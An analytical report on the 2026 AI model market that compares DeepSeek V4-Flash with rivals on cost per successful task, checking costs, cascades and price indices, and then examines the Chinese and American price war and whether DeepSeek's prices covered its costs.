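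None of this proves that DeepSeek trained on the test itself. Training on thousands of automatically checked programming tasks is an ordinary way to improve a programming agent, and it would legitimately raise a DeepSWE score. The outside results also count against the suspicion. The model improved on all nine evaluations in the Intelligence Index, including physics problems that have little to do with agents. Developers on Arena preferred its work without knowing which model had produced it, and such blind votes are harder to train for than a fixed set of tasks with a published checker.

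Tuning plausibly still explains part of the DeepSWE gain. Running both versions of V4-Flash in the leaderboard's common harness, and then on new tasks of the same kind, would show how much.

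## Comparing the cost of models that differ in ability

The 105-fold gap in cost per task suggests a simple argument: V4-Flash costs 105 times less than Claude Fable 5, so it is the better buy. The conclusion follows only if four things are true:

1. A task in the Intelligence Index costs 105 times as much on Fable 5 as on V4-Flash.
2. The ratio is similar for the buyer's own tasks.
3. An attempt by V4-Flash is worth as much to the buyer as an attempt by Fable 5.
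4. The buyer has no other costs, such as the time it takes to check the work.

The ratio was accurate on 3 August, within rounding, but it changes with the kind of work. On the programming test DeepSWE, Fable 5 cost an average of $21.63 per task at its highest setting, according to a copy of the June leaderboard, *DeepSWE v1.1* (2026). Together AI puts V4-Flash at about ten cents per task on the same 113 tasks, so the ratio there is more than 200. When two models are closer in price, even which one is cheaper can change. Chen et al., cited in *The Price of Thinking* (2026), found that the model with the lower token price actually cost more in about a third of 336 comparisons. With a hundredfold gap, though, V4-Flash is very likely cheaper per attempt on almost any work.

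The premise that both attempts are worth the same is much weaker. In late July, Artificial Analysis ranked Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol just behind Claude Opus 5 at the top of its index, roughly ten points above V4-Flash. On an easy job, such as copying the date and amount from an invoice, V4-Flash and a stronger model may both succeed nearly every time, in which case the buyer gains nothing from the stronger one. On harder jobs, the buyer also pays for failed attempts and has to find out which ones failed.

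### Cost per success

Suppose that each attempt costs *c*, that checking it costs *v*, and that it succeeds with probability *p*. The buyer needs 1 ÷ *p* attempts on average to get one success, so:

expected cost per success = (c + v) ÷ p

*Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El and colleagues, 2025) proposed this measure without the term for checking. That term matters a lot when one of the models is nearly free.

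Suppose V4-Flash solves half the tasks of a given kind at 3 cents per attempt, and Fable 5 solves 80 percent of them at $3.15 per attempt.

| Cost of checking one attempt | V4-Flash, per success | Fable 5, per success |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $0.06 | $3.94 |
| $1 | $2.06 | $5.19 |
| $5.17 | $10.40 | $10.40 |
| $10 | $20.06 | $16.44 |

If checking costs nothing, V4-Flash is 66 times cheaper than Fable 5. Its advantage shrinks quickly as checking gets more expensive, because it needs two checks per success and Fable 5 needs 1.25. The two models cost the same at $5.17 per check, which is about five minutes' work for someone paid $60 an hour. Running automatic tests costs far less than this, while having a lawyer read a draft contract costs far more.

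With *c₁* and *p₁* for the cheaper model and *c₂* and *p₂* for the stronger one, the break-even point is:

v = (p₁c₂ − p₂c₁) ÷ (p₂ − p₁)

The result depends heavily on the difference between the success rates. If V4-Flash solved 75 percent of the tasks instead of 50 percent, checking would have to cost about $47 for Fable 5 to be the better choice.

On DeepSWE, Fable 5 solved 70 percent of the tasks, and Together AI's figures imply about 53 percent for V4-Flash, close to the 54.4 percent that DeepSeek reported. Excluding the cost of checking, each solved task cost about 19 cents with V4-Flash and $31 with Fable 5. The two models would cost the same per solved task if checking each attempt cost about $67, which is more than an hour of the same $60-an-hour reviewer's time. That break-even point could be between $54 and $88, because the leaderboard gives Fable 5's success rate a margin of four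 points either way. For programming tasks of this kind, V4-Flash looks like the better buy even when a person reviews every attempt.

### When another attempt does not help

The formula holds only if attempts are independent, meaning that a failure doesn't change the chance of success on the next attempt. In practice, a failure often means the task is too hard for the model. Together AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 vs GPT-5.6 Sol on DeepSWE* (2026) reports that the official V4-Pro solved 62.8 percent of the tasks on the first attempt. If attempts were independent, it would have solved 98 percent within four attempts, but it solved 88.5 percent.

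Estimating cost from an average success rate makes a weak model look cheaper than it is. Suppose a model succeeds 90 percent of the time on half the tasks and 10 percent of the time on the rest. It needs an average of 1.1 attempts to complete an easy task and 10 to complete a hard one, or about 5.6 per task overall. Using its average success rate of 50 percent would give an estimate of only two.

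If a model can never solve a task, its cost per success is infinite, however low its price. Erol and colleagues account for this by adding a human expert who takes over whenever that is cheaper. They found that GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, could add two-digit numbers for about $0.00005 per problem, while OpenAI's much stronger o1 cost $0.019, about 350 times as much. But o1 was cheaper on problems from AIME, a difficult mathematics competition. With the expert as a fallback, a problem cost $14.67 on average with GPT-4o mini and $2.85 with o1, because the expert had to do far more of the work when paired with the smaller model.

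The check also has to be reliable. Suppose it wrongly accepts one bad attempt in ten. With the success rates in the first example, 9 percent of the work accepted from V4-Flash would be wrong, compared with 2.4 percent from Fable 5, because more of V4-Flash's attempts are bad. The formula leaves out the cost of those mistakes, which could easily exceed the price of either model.

### Using a cheap model for the easy tasks

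A customer can also use both models. In routing, software chooses a model for each task. It may sort the tasks in advance, sending invoices and bug reports to a cheap model and difficult programming to a strong one. Alternatively, it may try the cheap model on everything and pass on only the tasks that fail a check, an arrangement known as a cascade. The average model cost of a cascade is:

c₁ + (1 − p₁) × c₂

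Together AI used the attempts from its DeepSWE comparison to calculate the results of a cascade from V4-Flash to GPT-5.6 Luna. The cascade cost 38.5 cents per task, compared with 61 cents for Luna alone, and solved 78.9 percent of the tasks, more than Luna did. The 53 percent success rate above comes from these costs, since 38.5 cents is 10 cents plus about 47 percent of 61 cents.

Luna solved about 67 percent of all tasks but only about 55 percent of those that V4-Flash had failed, so the two models tend to fail on the same tasks. If their failures had been unrelated, the cascade would have solved about 85 percent of all tasks.

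In Together AI's other test, a cascade from V4-Pro to GPT-5.6 Sol solved 83.0 percent of the tasks at $3.35 each, while Sol alone solved 72.7 percent at $8.37. Two attempts by V4-Pro alone solved 78.5 percent, also more than a single attempt by Sol. At 24 cents per attempt, they would have cost about 33 cents per task on average.

Together AI makes money by hosting models, so it has an interest in customers adding a cheap open one. Its calculation also relies on the benchmark's hidden tests to decide when the first model has failed. Most customers have no such tests for new work, so they have to write them or pay someone to review the result.

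At the index's average costs, trying V4-Flash first and using Fable 5 only when it fails saves money if V4-Flash succeeds on more than 1 percent of tasks, assuming its answers can be checked reliably for free. If each check costs $1, the threshold rises to 25 percent.

Once a customer routes the easy work to a cheap model, that model's price has little effect on the total cost. Suppose V4-Flash does 80 percent of the tasks at 3 cents each and Fable 5 does the rest at $3.15 each. The average cost per task is 65 cents, about a fifth of the cost of using Fable 5 for everything, but Fable 5 still accounts for 96 percent of the bill. Replacing V4-Flash with a model that costs 7 cents per task would raise the total by only 5 percent.

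### Models with nearly the same score

Comparing models of similar ability avoids much of this difficulty. The closest rival to V4-Flash was Luna, which scored one index point higher. By Artificial Analysis's figures, V4-Flash still cost about 60 percent less per task after OpenAI's price cut, so Luna was about 2.5 times as expensive. But the rounded costs in *DeepSeek Pushes the Frontier Again* give a ratio of 1.7.

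Other models at this level cost much more. The same article puts Gemini 3.6 Flash at 50 cents per task. Willison's description of the Artificial Analysis chart places GLM-5.2 in a group of models that cost between 40 cents and $3.

| Model | Index score | Cost per task | Multiple of V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| V4-Flash | 50 | $0.03 | 1 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 51 | $0.05–0.07 | 1.7–2.5 |
| GLM-5.2 | 51 | at least $0.40 | at least 13 |
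| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 50 | $0.50 | 17 |

V4-Flash was the cheapest of the four by a small margin. Before its price cut, Luna had cost 21 cents, seven times as much as V4-Flash. A headline comparing models of equal ability would have depended almost entirely on whether it included Luna.

Models with equal scores can still differ on particular tasks. On DeepSWE, for example, Luna scored 14 points higher than V4-Flash but cost six times as much per attempt. According to AINauten's summary of the test, V4-Flash solved 4.8 times as many tasks per dollar. Luna can also read images, which V4-Flash cannot.

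V4-Flash soon lost its cost lead over Luna because DeepSeek raised its prices on 17 August. *DeepSeek V4 Pro gets refreshed* then gave both models 52 points, at 11 cents per task for V4-Flash and 5 cents for Luna. By September, Artificial Analysis had changed its index, and its *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731 vs GPT-5.6 Luna* listed V4-Flash at 35 points and 22 cents per task. Luna reached the same score for 9 cents at its second-highest reasoning setting. The cost ratio between the two models was almost the same as on launch day, but Luna was now the cheaper one.

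### Ability plotted against cost

Artificial Analysis plots each model's index score on the vertical axis and its cost per task on the horizontal axis, so the best combinations are at the upper left. The cost axis is logarithmic, so the step from 3 to 30 cents is as wide as the step from 30 cents to $3. On a linear axis that reached $3, V4-Flash and Luna would nearly overlap.

A model is on the Pareto frontier, the edge of this plot, if no other model is at least as good on both measures and better on one. V4-Flash was on the frontier at its release. Gemini 3.6 Flash was not, because V4-Flash had the same score at a lower cost.

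Willison describes V4-Flash as alone at the far left of the chart, where the frontier rises steeply. Anyone who wanted to spend less than 3 cents per task had to accept a much lower score. He puts every model that beat V4-Flash at 40 cents or more, so the chart apparently left out Luna, which would have been just to the right of V4-Flash, and made V4-Flash look more isolated than it was.

A place on the frontier is a modest distinction, because the cheapest model is always there, however weak, and so is the strongest, however expensive. The plot shows only two measures, so Gemini 3.6 Flash may still be the right choice for someone who needs fewer invented answers.

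A single model's score and cost can also vary with its reasoning setting. In September, Luna scored 22 points for 1 cent at the lowest of its five settings, 32 points for 4 cents at the middle one, and 38 points for 18 cents at the highest. Moving from the middle setting to the highest added six points and more than quadrupled the cost.

The best buy on the frontier depends on what a success is worth. At the invented success rates of 50 percent for V4-Flash and 80 percent for Fable 5, with time for only one attempt at each task, Fable 5 solves 30 more tasks out of 100 and costs $312 more, or $10.40 for each extra success. It is worth the money if the buyer values a solved task at more than $10.40. By contrast, CatalystNeuro's *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x* points to the many jobs, such as reading every scientific paper on a topic, where a model only has to be good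 enough and the buyer needs it thousands of times.

### How fast prices are falling

A conventional price index, called a matched-model index, tracks the price of each product from month to month. It would have shown no change when the official V4-Flash replaced the weaker preview at the same price, because it misses improvements that come from a new product sold at the old price.

Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, estimated how much this leaves out. The study combines 21,024 list prices with 4,605 benchmark scores, which Zhu used to place models on a common scale of ability. A regression then separates the effect of ability from the effect of time:

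ln p = α + βθ + δₜ + ε

Here *p* is a model's price per token, *θ* its ability, and *δₜ* the price level in month *t* for a model of constant ability. *β* measures how much more customers pay for greater ability, *α* is a constant, and *ε* covers everything else. In Zhu's main version, *β* is typically 0.56. A model one standard deviation more able than another would normally cost 75 percent more, since e^0.56 is about 1.75. If it is released at the same price as the less able model, its buyers pay 43 percent less than the going rate for its ability.

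From January 2025 to July 2026, matched-model methods show prices falling by 0.07 log points a year, or 7 percent. Zhu's quality-adjusted index fell by 0.51 log points, or about 40 percent. The average list price rose slightly over the period, so the index's whole fall came from better models. Half of it came in February and September 2025, when major new models entered the data. DeepSeek-R1 accounted for about a third of the February drop. The index showed no clear fall in the first seven months of 2026.

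The estimate is uncertain, with a 95 percent interval from 0.11 to 0.89, and it depends on which benchmarks define ability. Zhu flagged six that may have leaked into training data. Removing them left the ranking of models almost unchanged but altered the distances between them, and in one version of the calculation it lowered the annual fall from 0.89 to 0.38. The ten-point index gap between V4-Flash and Fable 5 likewise shows which model is stronger but is a poor guide to how much more the stronger one is worth.

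Zhu's first version, in August, gave higher figures of 0.10 and 0.73. It included August 2026 prices from a different source, and Zhu later dropped that month. Zhu also withdrew the first version's result on the price per completed task. Its token counts came from a single measurement in the summer of 2026, so the data cannot show whether that price rose or fell.

*The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) finds that quality-adjusted prices fall faster, by 71 percent a year. Its index gives more weight to heavily used models and also adjusts for speed and other features. The paper's matched-model index, which uses the same weights, rises by about 11 percent a year, partly because V4-Flash's price increased in August.

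Epoch AI's estimate is much higher than any of these. In *The plunging price of thought*, Roodman (2026) finds that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen 47 percent a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) report, for example, that a 75 percent score on GPQA Diamond cost $0.30 per question with an OpenAI reasoning model from January 2025 and $0.0004 with Luna less than 18 months later. Costs fall fastest just after a model first reaches a score, at 75-fold a year, and the rate slows to 4.7-fold two years later. Using Artificial Analysis's cost per task, CatalystNeuro estimates the latest yearly fall at about 30-fold.

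| Estimate | What it follows | Times cheaper after a year |
|---|---|---|
| Zhu, matched models | Each model's own price per token | 1.1 |
| Zhu, quality-adjusted | Typical price per token at constant ability | 1.7 |
| *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* | The same, weighted by use | 3.4 |
| Roodman and Bye | Lowest cost of reaching a fixed score | 13 |
| CatalystNeuro | Cost per task at a given level of ability | about 30 |

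Zhu's and Epoch AI's figures differ partly because Epoch AI looks only at the cheapest option. Suppose 100 equally able models cost $1 each and a new one enters at 10 cents. The lowest price falls by 90 percent, but the geometric average falls by only about 2 percent. Epoch AI's figure suits a buyer who is free to switch to the cheapest model, while Zhu's is better for measuring prices across the whole market.

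This can't be the main reason, though. Zhu also tracked the lowest price per token among models that met a minimum level of ability. That price fell by only 37 to 57 percent a year, depending on the minimum, whereas a 13-fold fall is a drop of 92 percent.

The number of tokens probably explains more. Zhu's index measures the price of a token, while Epoch AI's measures the cost of an answer, which also falls when a model uses fewer tokens. Even at Luna's reduced price of $1.20 per million output tokens, $0.0004 per question pays for at most about 330 of them. Luna therefore evidently reached that score with very little reasoning.

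The estimated fall in cost also depends on the choice of tests. Epoch AI used five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games, none of which resembles long office work, and the yearly fall ranged from 7-fold on some games to 19-fold on some mathematics. *The Price of Progress* (2025), using Erol and colleagues' measure, reports that the cost of a correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on one set of mathematics problems and 3.2-fold on another. Roodman and Bye themselves call benchmarks an imperfect proxy for what AI costs in the market.

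By a measure like Epoch AI's, costs fell unusually fast in July 2026. Early in the month, Luna was the cheapest of the models compared here with a score of at least 50, at 21 cents per task. OpenAI's price cut on 30 July lowered the minimum to between 5 and 7 cents, and a day later V4-Flash lowered it to 3 cents. At Epoch AI's average rate, this sevenfold fall would have taken about nine months. OpenAI's cut contributed more to it than DeepSeek's release did.

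## The price war among AI model makers

OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80 percent on 30 July, and DeepSeek released V4-Flash the next day. Axios described July as the start of "a full-scale price war". In a price war, competitors repeatedly cut their prices in response to each other's cuts. Prices can also fall without a price war if suppliers pass on lower costs.

Suppose two suppliers split a market of 100 million tokens equally, charge $1 per million, and spend 40 cents per million on serving them. Each earns $30. If one cuts its price to 90 cents and wins three quarters of the market, it earns $37.50. Once the other matches the cut, they split the market equally again and each earns $25, less than before, yet either could still gain by cutting again. Language models suit this pattern because many customers can switch suppliers by editing a few settings.

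Chinese AI companies had already been through one round of price cuts. In May 2024, DeepSeek offered its V2 model at 1 yuan per million input tokens and 2 yuan per million output tokens. By the end of that month, Zhipu, ByteDance, Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent had also cut their prices. Alibaba cut the price of one model by 97 percent, and Baidu made two smaller models free. In July 2026, V4-Flash had the same two list prices as V2 had two years earlier, so DeepSeek's newer cuts were to other prices.

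### DeepSeek's prices from April to July

DeepSeek made nearly all its cuts within three days of the April preview. Java Tech Enthusiast's *DeepSeek V4 Slashes Prices by 75%* reports that it took 75 percent off V4-Pro within 24 hours, in an offer originally due to end on 5 May. 雷达财经's *DeepSeek涨价，“价格屠夫”梁文锋“收刀* (2026) reports that on 26 April DeepSeek announced it would cut the price of cache hits on both models to a tenth of the launch price, though The Next Web dated this cut to 27 April. The price for V4-Flash fell from 0.2 yuan to 0.02.

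The table lists prices in dollars per million tokens. The last column gives the cost of the 50-call agent session from the section on caching, assuming all repeated input is read from the cache.

| Model and date | Cache hit | New input | Output | Session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V4-Flash, 24 April | $0.028 | $0.14 | $0.28 | 12 cents |
| V4-Flash, after the cut | $0.0028 | $0.14 | $0.28 | 4 cents |
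| V4-Pro, 24 April | $0.145 | $1.74 | $3.48 | 86 cents |
| V4-Pro, after both cuts | $0.0036 | $0.435 | $0.87 | 11 cents |

The session became two thirds cheaper on V4-Flash, even though the model's prices for new input and output never changed. On V4-Pro, the two cuts together reduced the session's cost to one eighth of what it had been.

DeepSeek extended its 75% discount on V4-Pro to the end of May. On 23 May it announced that the lower prices would be permanent, according to Reuters' *China's DeepSeek to make permanent 75% price cut* (2026). Prices therefore did not fall again in May, although some headlines suggested they had.

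At launch, DeepSeek had blamed V4-Pro's high price on a shortage of advanced computing power. It expected the price to fall sharply once Huawei's Ascend 950 systems became available in large numbers in the second half of 2026, as Digital Pakistan's *DeepSeek V4 Pro dropped 75% price cut permanently* reports. The company did not tell Reuters whether more Huawei chips explained the permanent cut. More chips can hardly explain the original discount, which came a day after DeepSeek complained of the shortage and looks more like an attempt to win customers.

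The next announcement, on 29 June, was of a price increase. DeepSeek said it would charge double for seven hours a day (9:00–12:00 and 14:00–18:00 Beijing time) once the official V4 came out in mid-July (TechNode, *DeepSeek to launch V4 in mid-July with new peak-time API pricing*, 2026). V4-Flash's output price would have risen from 2 yuan to 4 during those hours.

Sources disagree on whether DeepSeek's peak prices began in mid-July. Xu (2026) wrote in *China's DeepSeek Warns of ‘Significant’ Price Increase After Undercutting US AI Rivals* that they did, but Caixin's *DeepSeek launches V4-Pro and raises API prices by as much as 1,100%* (2026) gives V4-Pro a flat price until the August increase. Caixin is probably right, because DeepSeek had tied the surcharge to a release that slipped to the end of July, and Artificial Analysis still found V4-Flash at its April price on launch day.

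### What the other Chinese companies charged

Rivals' prices in July and early August ranged from a few times to more than fifty times DeepSeek's. The table converts yuan at 6.8 to the dollar and uses the same token count for every model's session, although in practice the counts would differ.

| Company and model | Latest move | Cache hit | New input | Output | Session |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
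| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 31 July: better version, same price | $0.0028 | $0.14 | $0.28 | $0.04 |
| Tencent Hy3 | 6 July: launch with lower fees | $0.04 | $0.15 | $0.59 | $0.17 |
| MiniMax M3 | 6 July: half price on Tencent's CloudBase | $0.06 | $0.31 | $1.24 | $0.30 |
| ByteDance Doubao 2.1 Pro | June: launch | $0.18 | $0.88 | $4.41 | $0.91 |
| Z.AI GLM-5.2 | Same price as GLM-5.1 | $0.26 | $1.40 | $4.40 | $1.25 |
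| Alibaba Qwen3.8-Max | 3 August: launch below its predecessor's list price | $0.25 | $2.00 | $6.00 | $1.37 |
| Moonshot Kimi K3 | Mid-July: launch at a much higher price | $0.30 | $3.00 | $15.00 | $2.10 |

Tencent "slashed developer usage fees" when it launched Hy3, according to Caixin's *Tencent Launches Final Hunyuan 3 Model With Free AI-Agent Feature* (2026). The Standard's *Tencent's Hunyuan releases Hy3 available on WorkBuddy and more* lists the new prices as 1 yuan for input, 4 yuan for output and 0.25 yuan for cache hits. Hy3's list price for new input was close to V4-Flash's, but its cache hits cost 13 times as much, so an agent session would cost about four times as much.

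The price cuts for MiniMax M3 brought two Tencent services down to what MiniMax had charged since the launch, so they are less significant than they seem. VentureBeat's *MiniMax M3 debuts, eclipsing GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro* gives a special launch price of $0.30 for input and $1.20 for output. Tencent Cloud halved its price for M3 in mid-June, and *Notice on MiniMax-M3 Model Price Reduction* announced the same cut for CloudBase from 6 July.

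Alibaba's launch of Qwen3.8-Max could count as either a price cut or a price increase. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* gives the price as $2 for input and $6 for output. That was 20 percent below the list price of Qwen3.7-Max, according to *Qwen 3.8 Max API Pricing*, a page from CometAPI, which resells access to models. But Alibaba was selling the older model at half price at the time. If both figures are right, the new model cost 60 percent more than customers were paying for the old one.

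ByteDance launched Doubao 2.1 Pro in June at 6 yuan for input and 30 yuan for output (iTiger's *Doubao AI Model 2.1 Launches with Over 10x Token Usage Growth*). A second version, Turbo, cost about half as much (itnews.pages.dev's *ByteDance's Volcano Engine Denies IPO Plans, Unveils Doubao 2.1*). Even Turbo's output cost more than seven times as much as V4-Flash's.

### The companies that raised prices

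Moonshot made the most striking increase. Its Kimi price page lists K3 at $15 per million output tokens. According to 雷达财经, that is nearly four times the previous model's price, and input costs more than three times as much. Fortune's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026) called K3 expensive by Chinese standards. K3 was also the strongest Chinese model, and demand was so high that Moonshot temporarily stopped accepting new consumer subscriptions to save computing power for existing subscribers.

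Z.AI, also known as Zhipu, raised its prices three times in 2026. The first increase, in February, added at least 30 percent to the price of its coding service for new subscribers, according to Reuters' *Chinese AI startup Zhipu hikes prices for coding plan as demand rises* (2026). In April it launched GLM-5.1, which cost 8 percent more than GLM-5 Turbo for cache hits, 10 percent more for output and 17 percent more for new input, according to the company's *Pricing* page. GLM-5.2 then kept GLM-5.1's prices, according to LLM Gateway's *GLM-5.2*.

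Xu reports that Tencent Cloud also raised prices twice in 2026, although Tencent cut them for particular models. DeepSeek also raised prices in August.

DeepSeek cut its prices in the second quarter of 2026, but average prices for Chinese models were higher that quarter than in early 2025, according to Morgan Stanley estimates reported by 雷达财经. The average input price was 4.9 yuan per million tokens, up 48 percent from the first quarter of 2025, and the average output price was 21.9 yuan, up 80 percent. These averages probably mix cheap old models with better new ones, so they don't show that customers paid more for the same ability. But they are hard to reconcile with a price war across the whole market.

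### Whether it was a price war

The price cuts of May and June best fit the definition of a price war. The phone and electric car maker Xiaomi cut prices for its MiMo-V2.5 model by up to 99 percent. *DeepSeek V4 Pushes China's AI Rivals to Slash Prices* (Jungco, 2026) describes Xiaomi's cuts as a response to pressure from DeepSeek. Soon afterwards, *AI for less* (Jiang, 2026) reported that the Chinese price war was deepening. Analysts told Jiang that models were becoming more alike and cheaper to serve, and compared the discounts to a land grab.

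By July, the cuts were mostly on cheaper models, while the strongest Chinese model cost far more than its predecessor. After OpenAI's July cut, DeepSeek kept V4-Flash's price unchanged for two and a half weeks and then raised it. Zhu Yingli of the Chinese news outlet LatePost describes a similar split, in which some companies compete on cost, others on performance, and at least one charges frontier prices for frontier ability. "Price war" therefore fairly describes the cheap end of the market from late April to July, but not Chinese AI as a whole that summer.

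The effect on revenue helps explain why companies took different routes. After Xiaomi's cut, use of MiMo-V2.5 on OpenRouter rose about elevenfold in a week, to 1.7 trillion tokens. If the full 99 percent cut had applied to every token, Xiaomi would have needed a hundredfold increase in use to earn as much as before. KrASIA's *ByteDance raises Volcano Engine's MaaS revenue target on Seedance 2.0 growth* reports that, according to Z.AI's chief executive, the company's API prices rose by about 83 percent in the first quarter while usage grew by 400 percent. If both figures cover the same period and customers, revenue grew about ninefold (1.83 × 5).

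Z.AI had a strong coding model when demand for coding agents was growing quickly, so its growth doesn't show that raising prices attracts customers. It might have grown even faster at its old prices, but it had little reason to join the price cuts.

### OpenAI's price cut

Three weeks after launching GPT-5.6 Luna, OpenAI cut its price from $1 to $0.20 per million input tokens and from $6 to $1.20 per million output tokens. It also cut the price of GPT-5.6 Terra, the mid-sized version, by 20 percent and left the price of Sol, the strongest, unchanged.

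Luna now cost less than MiniMax M3 for new input and about the same for output. Among the Chinese models in the table, only V4-Flash and Hy3 still had lower list prices, so an American company had undercut most of its Chinese rivals, at least per token.

*Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (OpenAI, 2026) attributes the price cuts to greater efficiency. The company says Sol rewrote some of the software that runs the models, which helped cut the cost of serving them by 20 percent, and ran experiments that raised the efficiency of generating tokens by more than 15 percent. If the two gains are separate and apply fully to Luna, they reduce its serving cost by about 30 percent (1 − 0.8 ÷ 1.15). That would cover Terra's price cut but not Luna's.

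OpenAI also credits years of earlier improvements for the lower price. Most of those must already have reduced Luna's serving cost when it launched at five times the price. Either the original price included a very large margin, or OpenAI accepted a much smaller margin at the end of July. Competition could have been a motive in either case, though the announcement doesn't mention Chinese rivals.

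OpenAI's choice of models to cut also suggests that Chinese competition played a part, since it made its deepest cut where cheap Chinese models were closest in ability and none at the top of its range. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) reports that Chinese open-weight models had put pressure on OpenAI and Anthropic to justify their prices. Liu (2026), in *China's AI catch-up is forcing Silicon Valley to cut prices*, goes further and attributes the American cuts to China's progress. Kimi K3 and DeepSeek's April prices could have prompted the cuts, but the official V4-Flash can't have, because it came out a day later.

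OpenAI's announcement also claims that Luna outperformed Claude Fable 5 on Agents' Last Exam at an estimated cost per task nearly 99 percent lower. Reuters later reported a similar claim about V4-Flash. So within a few days, two companies' models were each about a hundred times cheaper than Fable 5 on some test, partly because Fable 5 was exceptionally expensive.

Other American companies also competed on price, though not always by cutting it. Axios lists three efficiency-focused Gemini models from Google, a low-priced model from Meta, and SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5, which cost the same as Luna before its price cut. Axios described Anthropic as the main holdout. Anthropic kept its top prices but dropped a planned increase for a cheaper model, Sonnet 5, according to the Business Times, which carried Liu's article.

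OpenAI would earn as much from Luna as before only if customers used it five times as much. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on a podcast that usage would be high enough for the company to pay for training without very high margins.

### Competing explanations

A Reuters report carried by AsiaOne described the low prices as part of a global fight for customers, with Chinese companies targeting businesses that want to deploy AI cheaply. American firms were among the buyers. Fortune reports that the programming company Cursor used a Kimi model to help build its coding agent, and that the delivery company DoorDash gave lower-level work to Kimi K2.6. Competition for customers explains why a company would accept thin margins for a time, but not why Moonshot, which has some of the best-known American customers, raised its prices so much.

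Xinhua's *오픈AI발 가격 경쟁에 중국 LLM도 가세...상용화 역량이 성패 가른다* (2026) instead describes OpenAI as starting the price competition and Chinese companies as adjusting to it. Industry observers told the state news agency that OpenAI was using its scale to make it harder for others to enter the market, especially companies that rent their computing power and don't yet make a profit. This account fits Luna's new price, but Xinhua's main example of a Chinese adjustment is DeepSeek's August price increase, and a company under pressure from a cheaper rival would normally cut prices.

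Wallstreetcn (华尔街见闻), a financial news site, argued in its article on the three-cent estimate that the industry had moved from competing on ability to competing on cost. Wang Peng of the Beijing Academy of Social Sciences told Global Times much the same. Their view is plausible for routine work, where several models are good enough and buyers can choose the cheapest.

Morgan Stanley drew the opposite conclusion in its August research on Chinese models. The bank expects model ability, not price, to decide which companies survive, because low prices leave less money to train the next model. The two views mostly apply to different customers. For the most demanding work, events in 2026 support the bank's view, since Moonshot and Z.AI both raised prices and still had more demand than they could easily serve.

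A shortage of computing power best explains the price increases. The Next Web's *DeepSeek breaks China's AI price war with peak-hour surge pricing* (2026) suggested on 1 July that the price war might be cooling because DeepSeek did not have enough chips to serve everyone at once. A supplier in that position gains little from cutting its prices, because it can't handle the extra traffic.

Within days, Tencent's price cut of 6 July and the launch of Hy3 brought so much demand that its systems were temporarily overloaded and it had to add capacity (Caixin's *Tencent Expands AI Computing Capacity After Hy3 Demand Surge* (2026)). DeepSeek's service went down for about four hours on 22 July. On the morning of 4 August, the day after the Reuters report, users found the V4-Flash API almost unusable, and the programming platform OpenCode warned of errors caused by a lack of capacity.

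National figures suggest that the problem was widespread. 雷达财经 cites an estimate by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute, that demand for AI computing in the first quarter was 417 percent higher than a year earlier, while effective supply had grown by 128 percent. If supply had matched demand a year earlier, it would have met only 44 percent of demand by the first quarter. The estimate depends heavily on how the institute measured demand, because people ask for more of something when it is nearly free.

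### Developers, officials and investors

Many developers used V4-Flash. It ranked first on OpenRouter for three weeks in a row, processing 7.22 trillion tokens in the week ending 2 August, 8.83 trillion the next week and 11.2 trillion the week after, a rise of 55 percent in two weeks. Some customers may have hurried to finish work in the last of those weeks, since DeepSeek announced its higher prices on 13 August. OpenRouter also attracts people who compare prices, so its ranking overstates how popular a cheap model is elsewhere.

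OpenCode reported that usage and new subscriptions each rose about 30 percent after the launch, according to Shen. It also said V4-Flash had handled 8 trillion tokens in one day, more than OpenRouter recorded in the whole launch week. If that figure is right, OpenRouter captures only a small part of the model's use.

Users in China and abroad began to speak of a DeepSeek "kill line" on Artificial Analysis' chart of ability and cost. A model falls on the wrong side if it is weaker than V4-Flash and costs more, or if it is about as good and costs much more. Models in the first group, which included DeepSeek's own V4-Pro preview, are off the Pareto frontier. Kimi K3 and Claude Fable 5 stayed on the right side despite their prices because they were clearly better.

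The Chinese government has campaigned against "involution", its term for ruinous competition, in industries such as solar panels, electric cars and food delivery. State media took a friendlier view of cheap AI. In June, the Global Times article *Global AI token prices plunge as technology improves* (2026) attributed the price cuts to technical progress as well as stronger competition, and described them as part of a shift to high-quality growth. In August, Xinhua wrote that a technical lead was no longer enough to make a profit and that companies would have to show they could sell their models.

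Investors had more reason to welcome price increases than price cuts. Z.AI's shares rose by nearly 19 percent at one point on 8 April, after its second price increase of the year, according to Wallstreetcn's *KNOWLEDGE ATLAS Raises Prices by Another 10% and Releases GLM-5.1, Stock Surges!* (2026). The company had also released GLM-5.1 that week, which may have contributed to the rise. When DeepSeek raised its own prices in August, the Chinese broker Zheshang Securities said the move had dispelled fears of endless price competition among model makers and supported higher valuations for Chinese AI companies.

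The American companies worried that DeepSeek's prices would limit what they could charge. Rai (2026) wrote in *DeepSeek increases prices for AI services by multiple times* that those prices had raised questions about the planned share listings of OpenAI and Anthropic. DeepSeek was also preparing a listing, and its founder, Liang Wenfeng, would have to balance investors' expectations against rapid growth and the cost of more computing power.

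## Whether DeepSeek's price covered its costs

A customer who paid DeepSeek 28 cents for a million output tokens could not tell whether the company made or lost money on them. Whether it made money also depends on which costs the price has to cover.

The marginal cost is the cost of producing one more token. If a running server has room for another request, this is little more than the cost of the electricity. When every server is full, the marginal cost is much higher because DeepSeek has to rent another server or take one away from other work. The serving cost is the whole expense of running the model divided by the number of tokens it produces. The full cost also includes research, training, the rest of the staff and idle hardware.

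A price can be well above the serving cost but well below the full cost. Suppose a company spends $20 million a year serving a model, sells the output for $50 million and spends $100 million developing the next model. It earns $30 million on serving but loses $70 million overall.

### The case for a subsidy

The argument that DeepSeek subsidised V4-Flash has three premises: the price was below the serving cost, DeepSeek had money to cover the difference, and it had a reason to do so.

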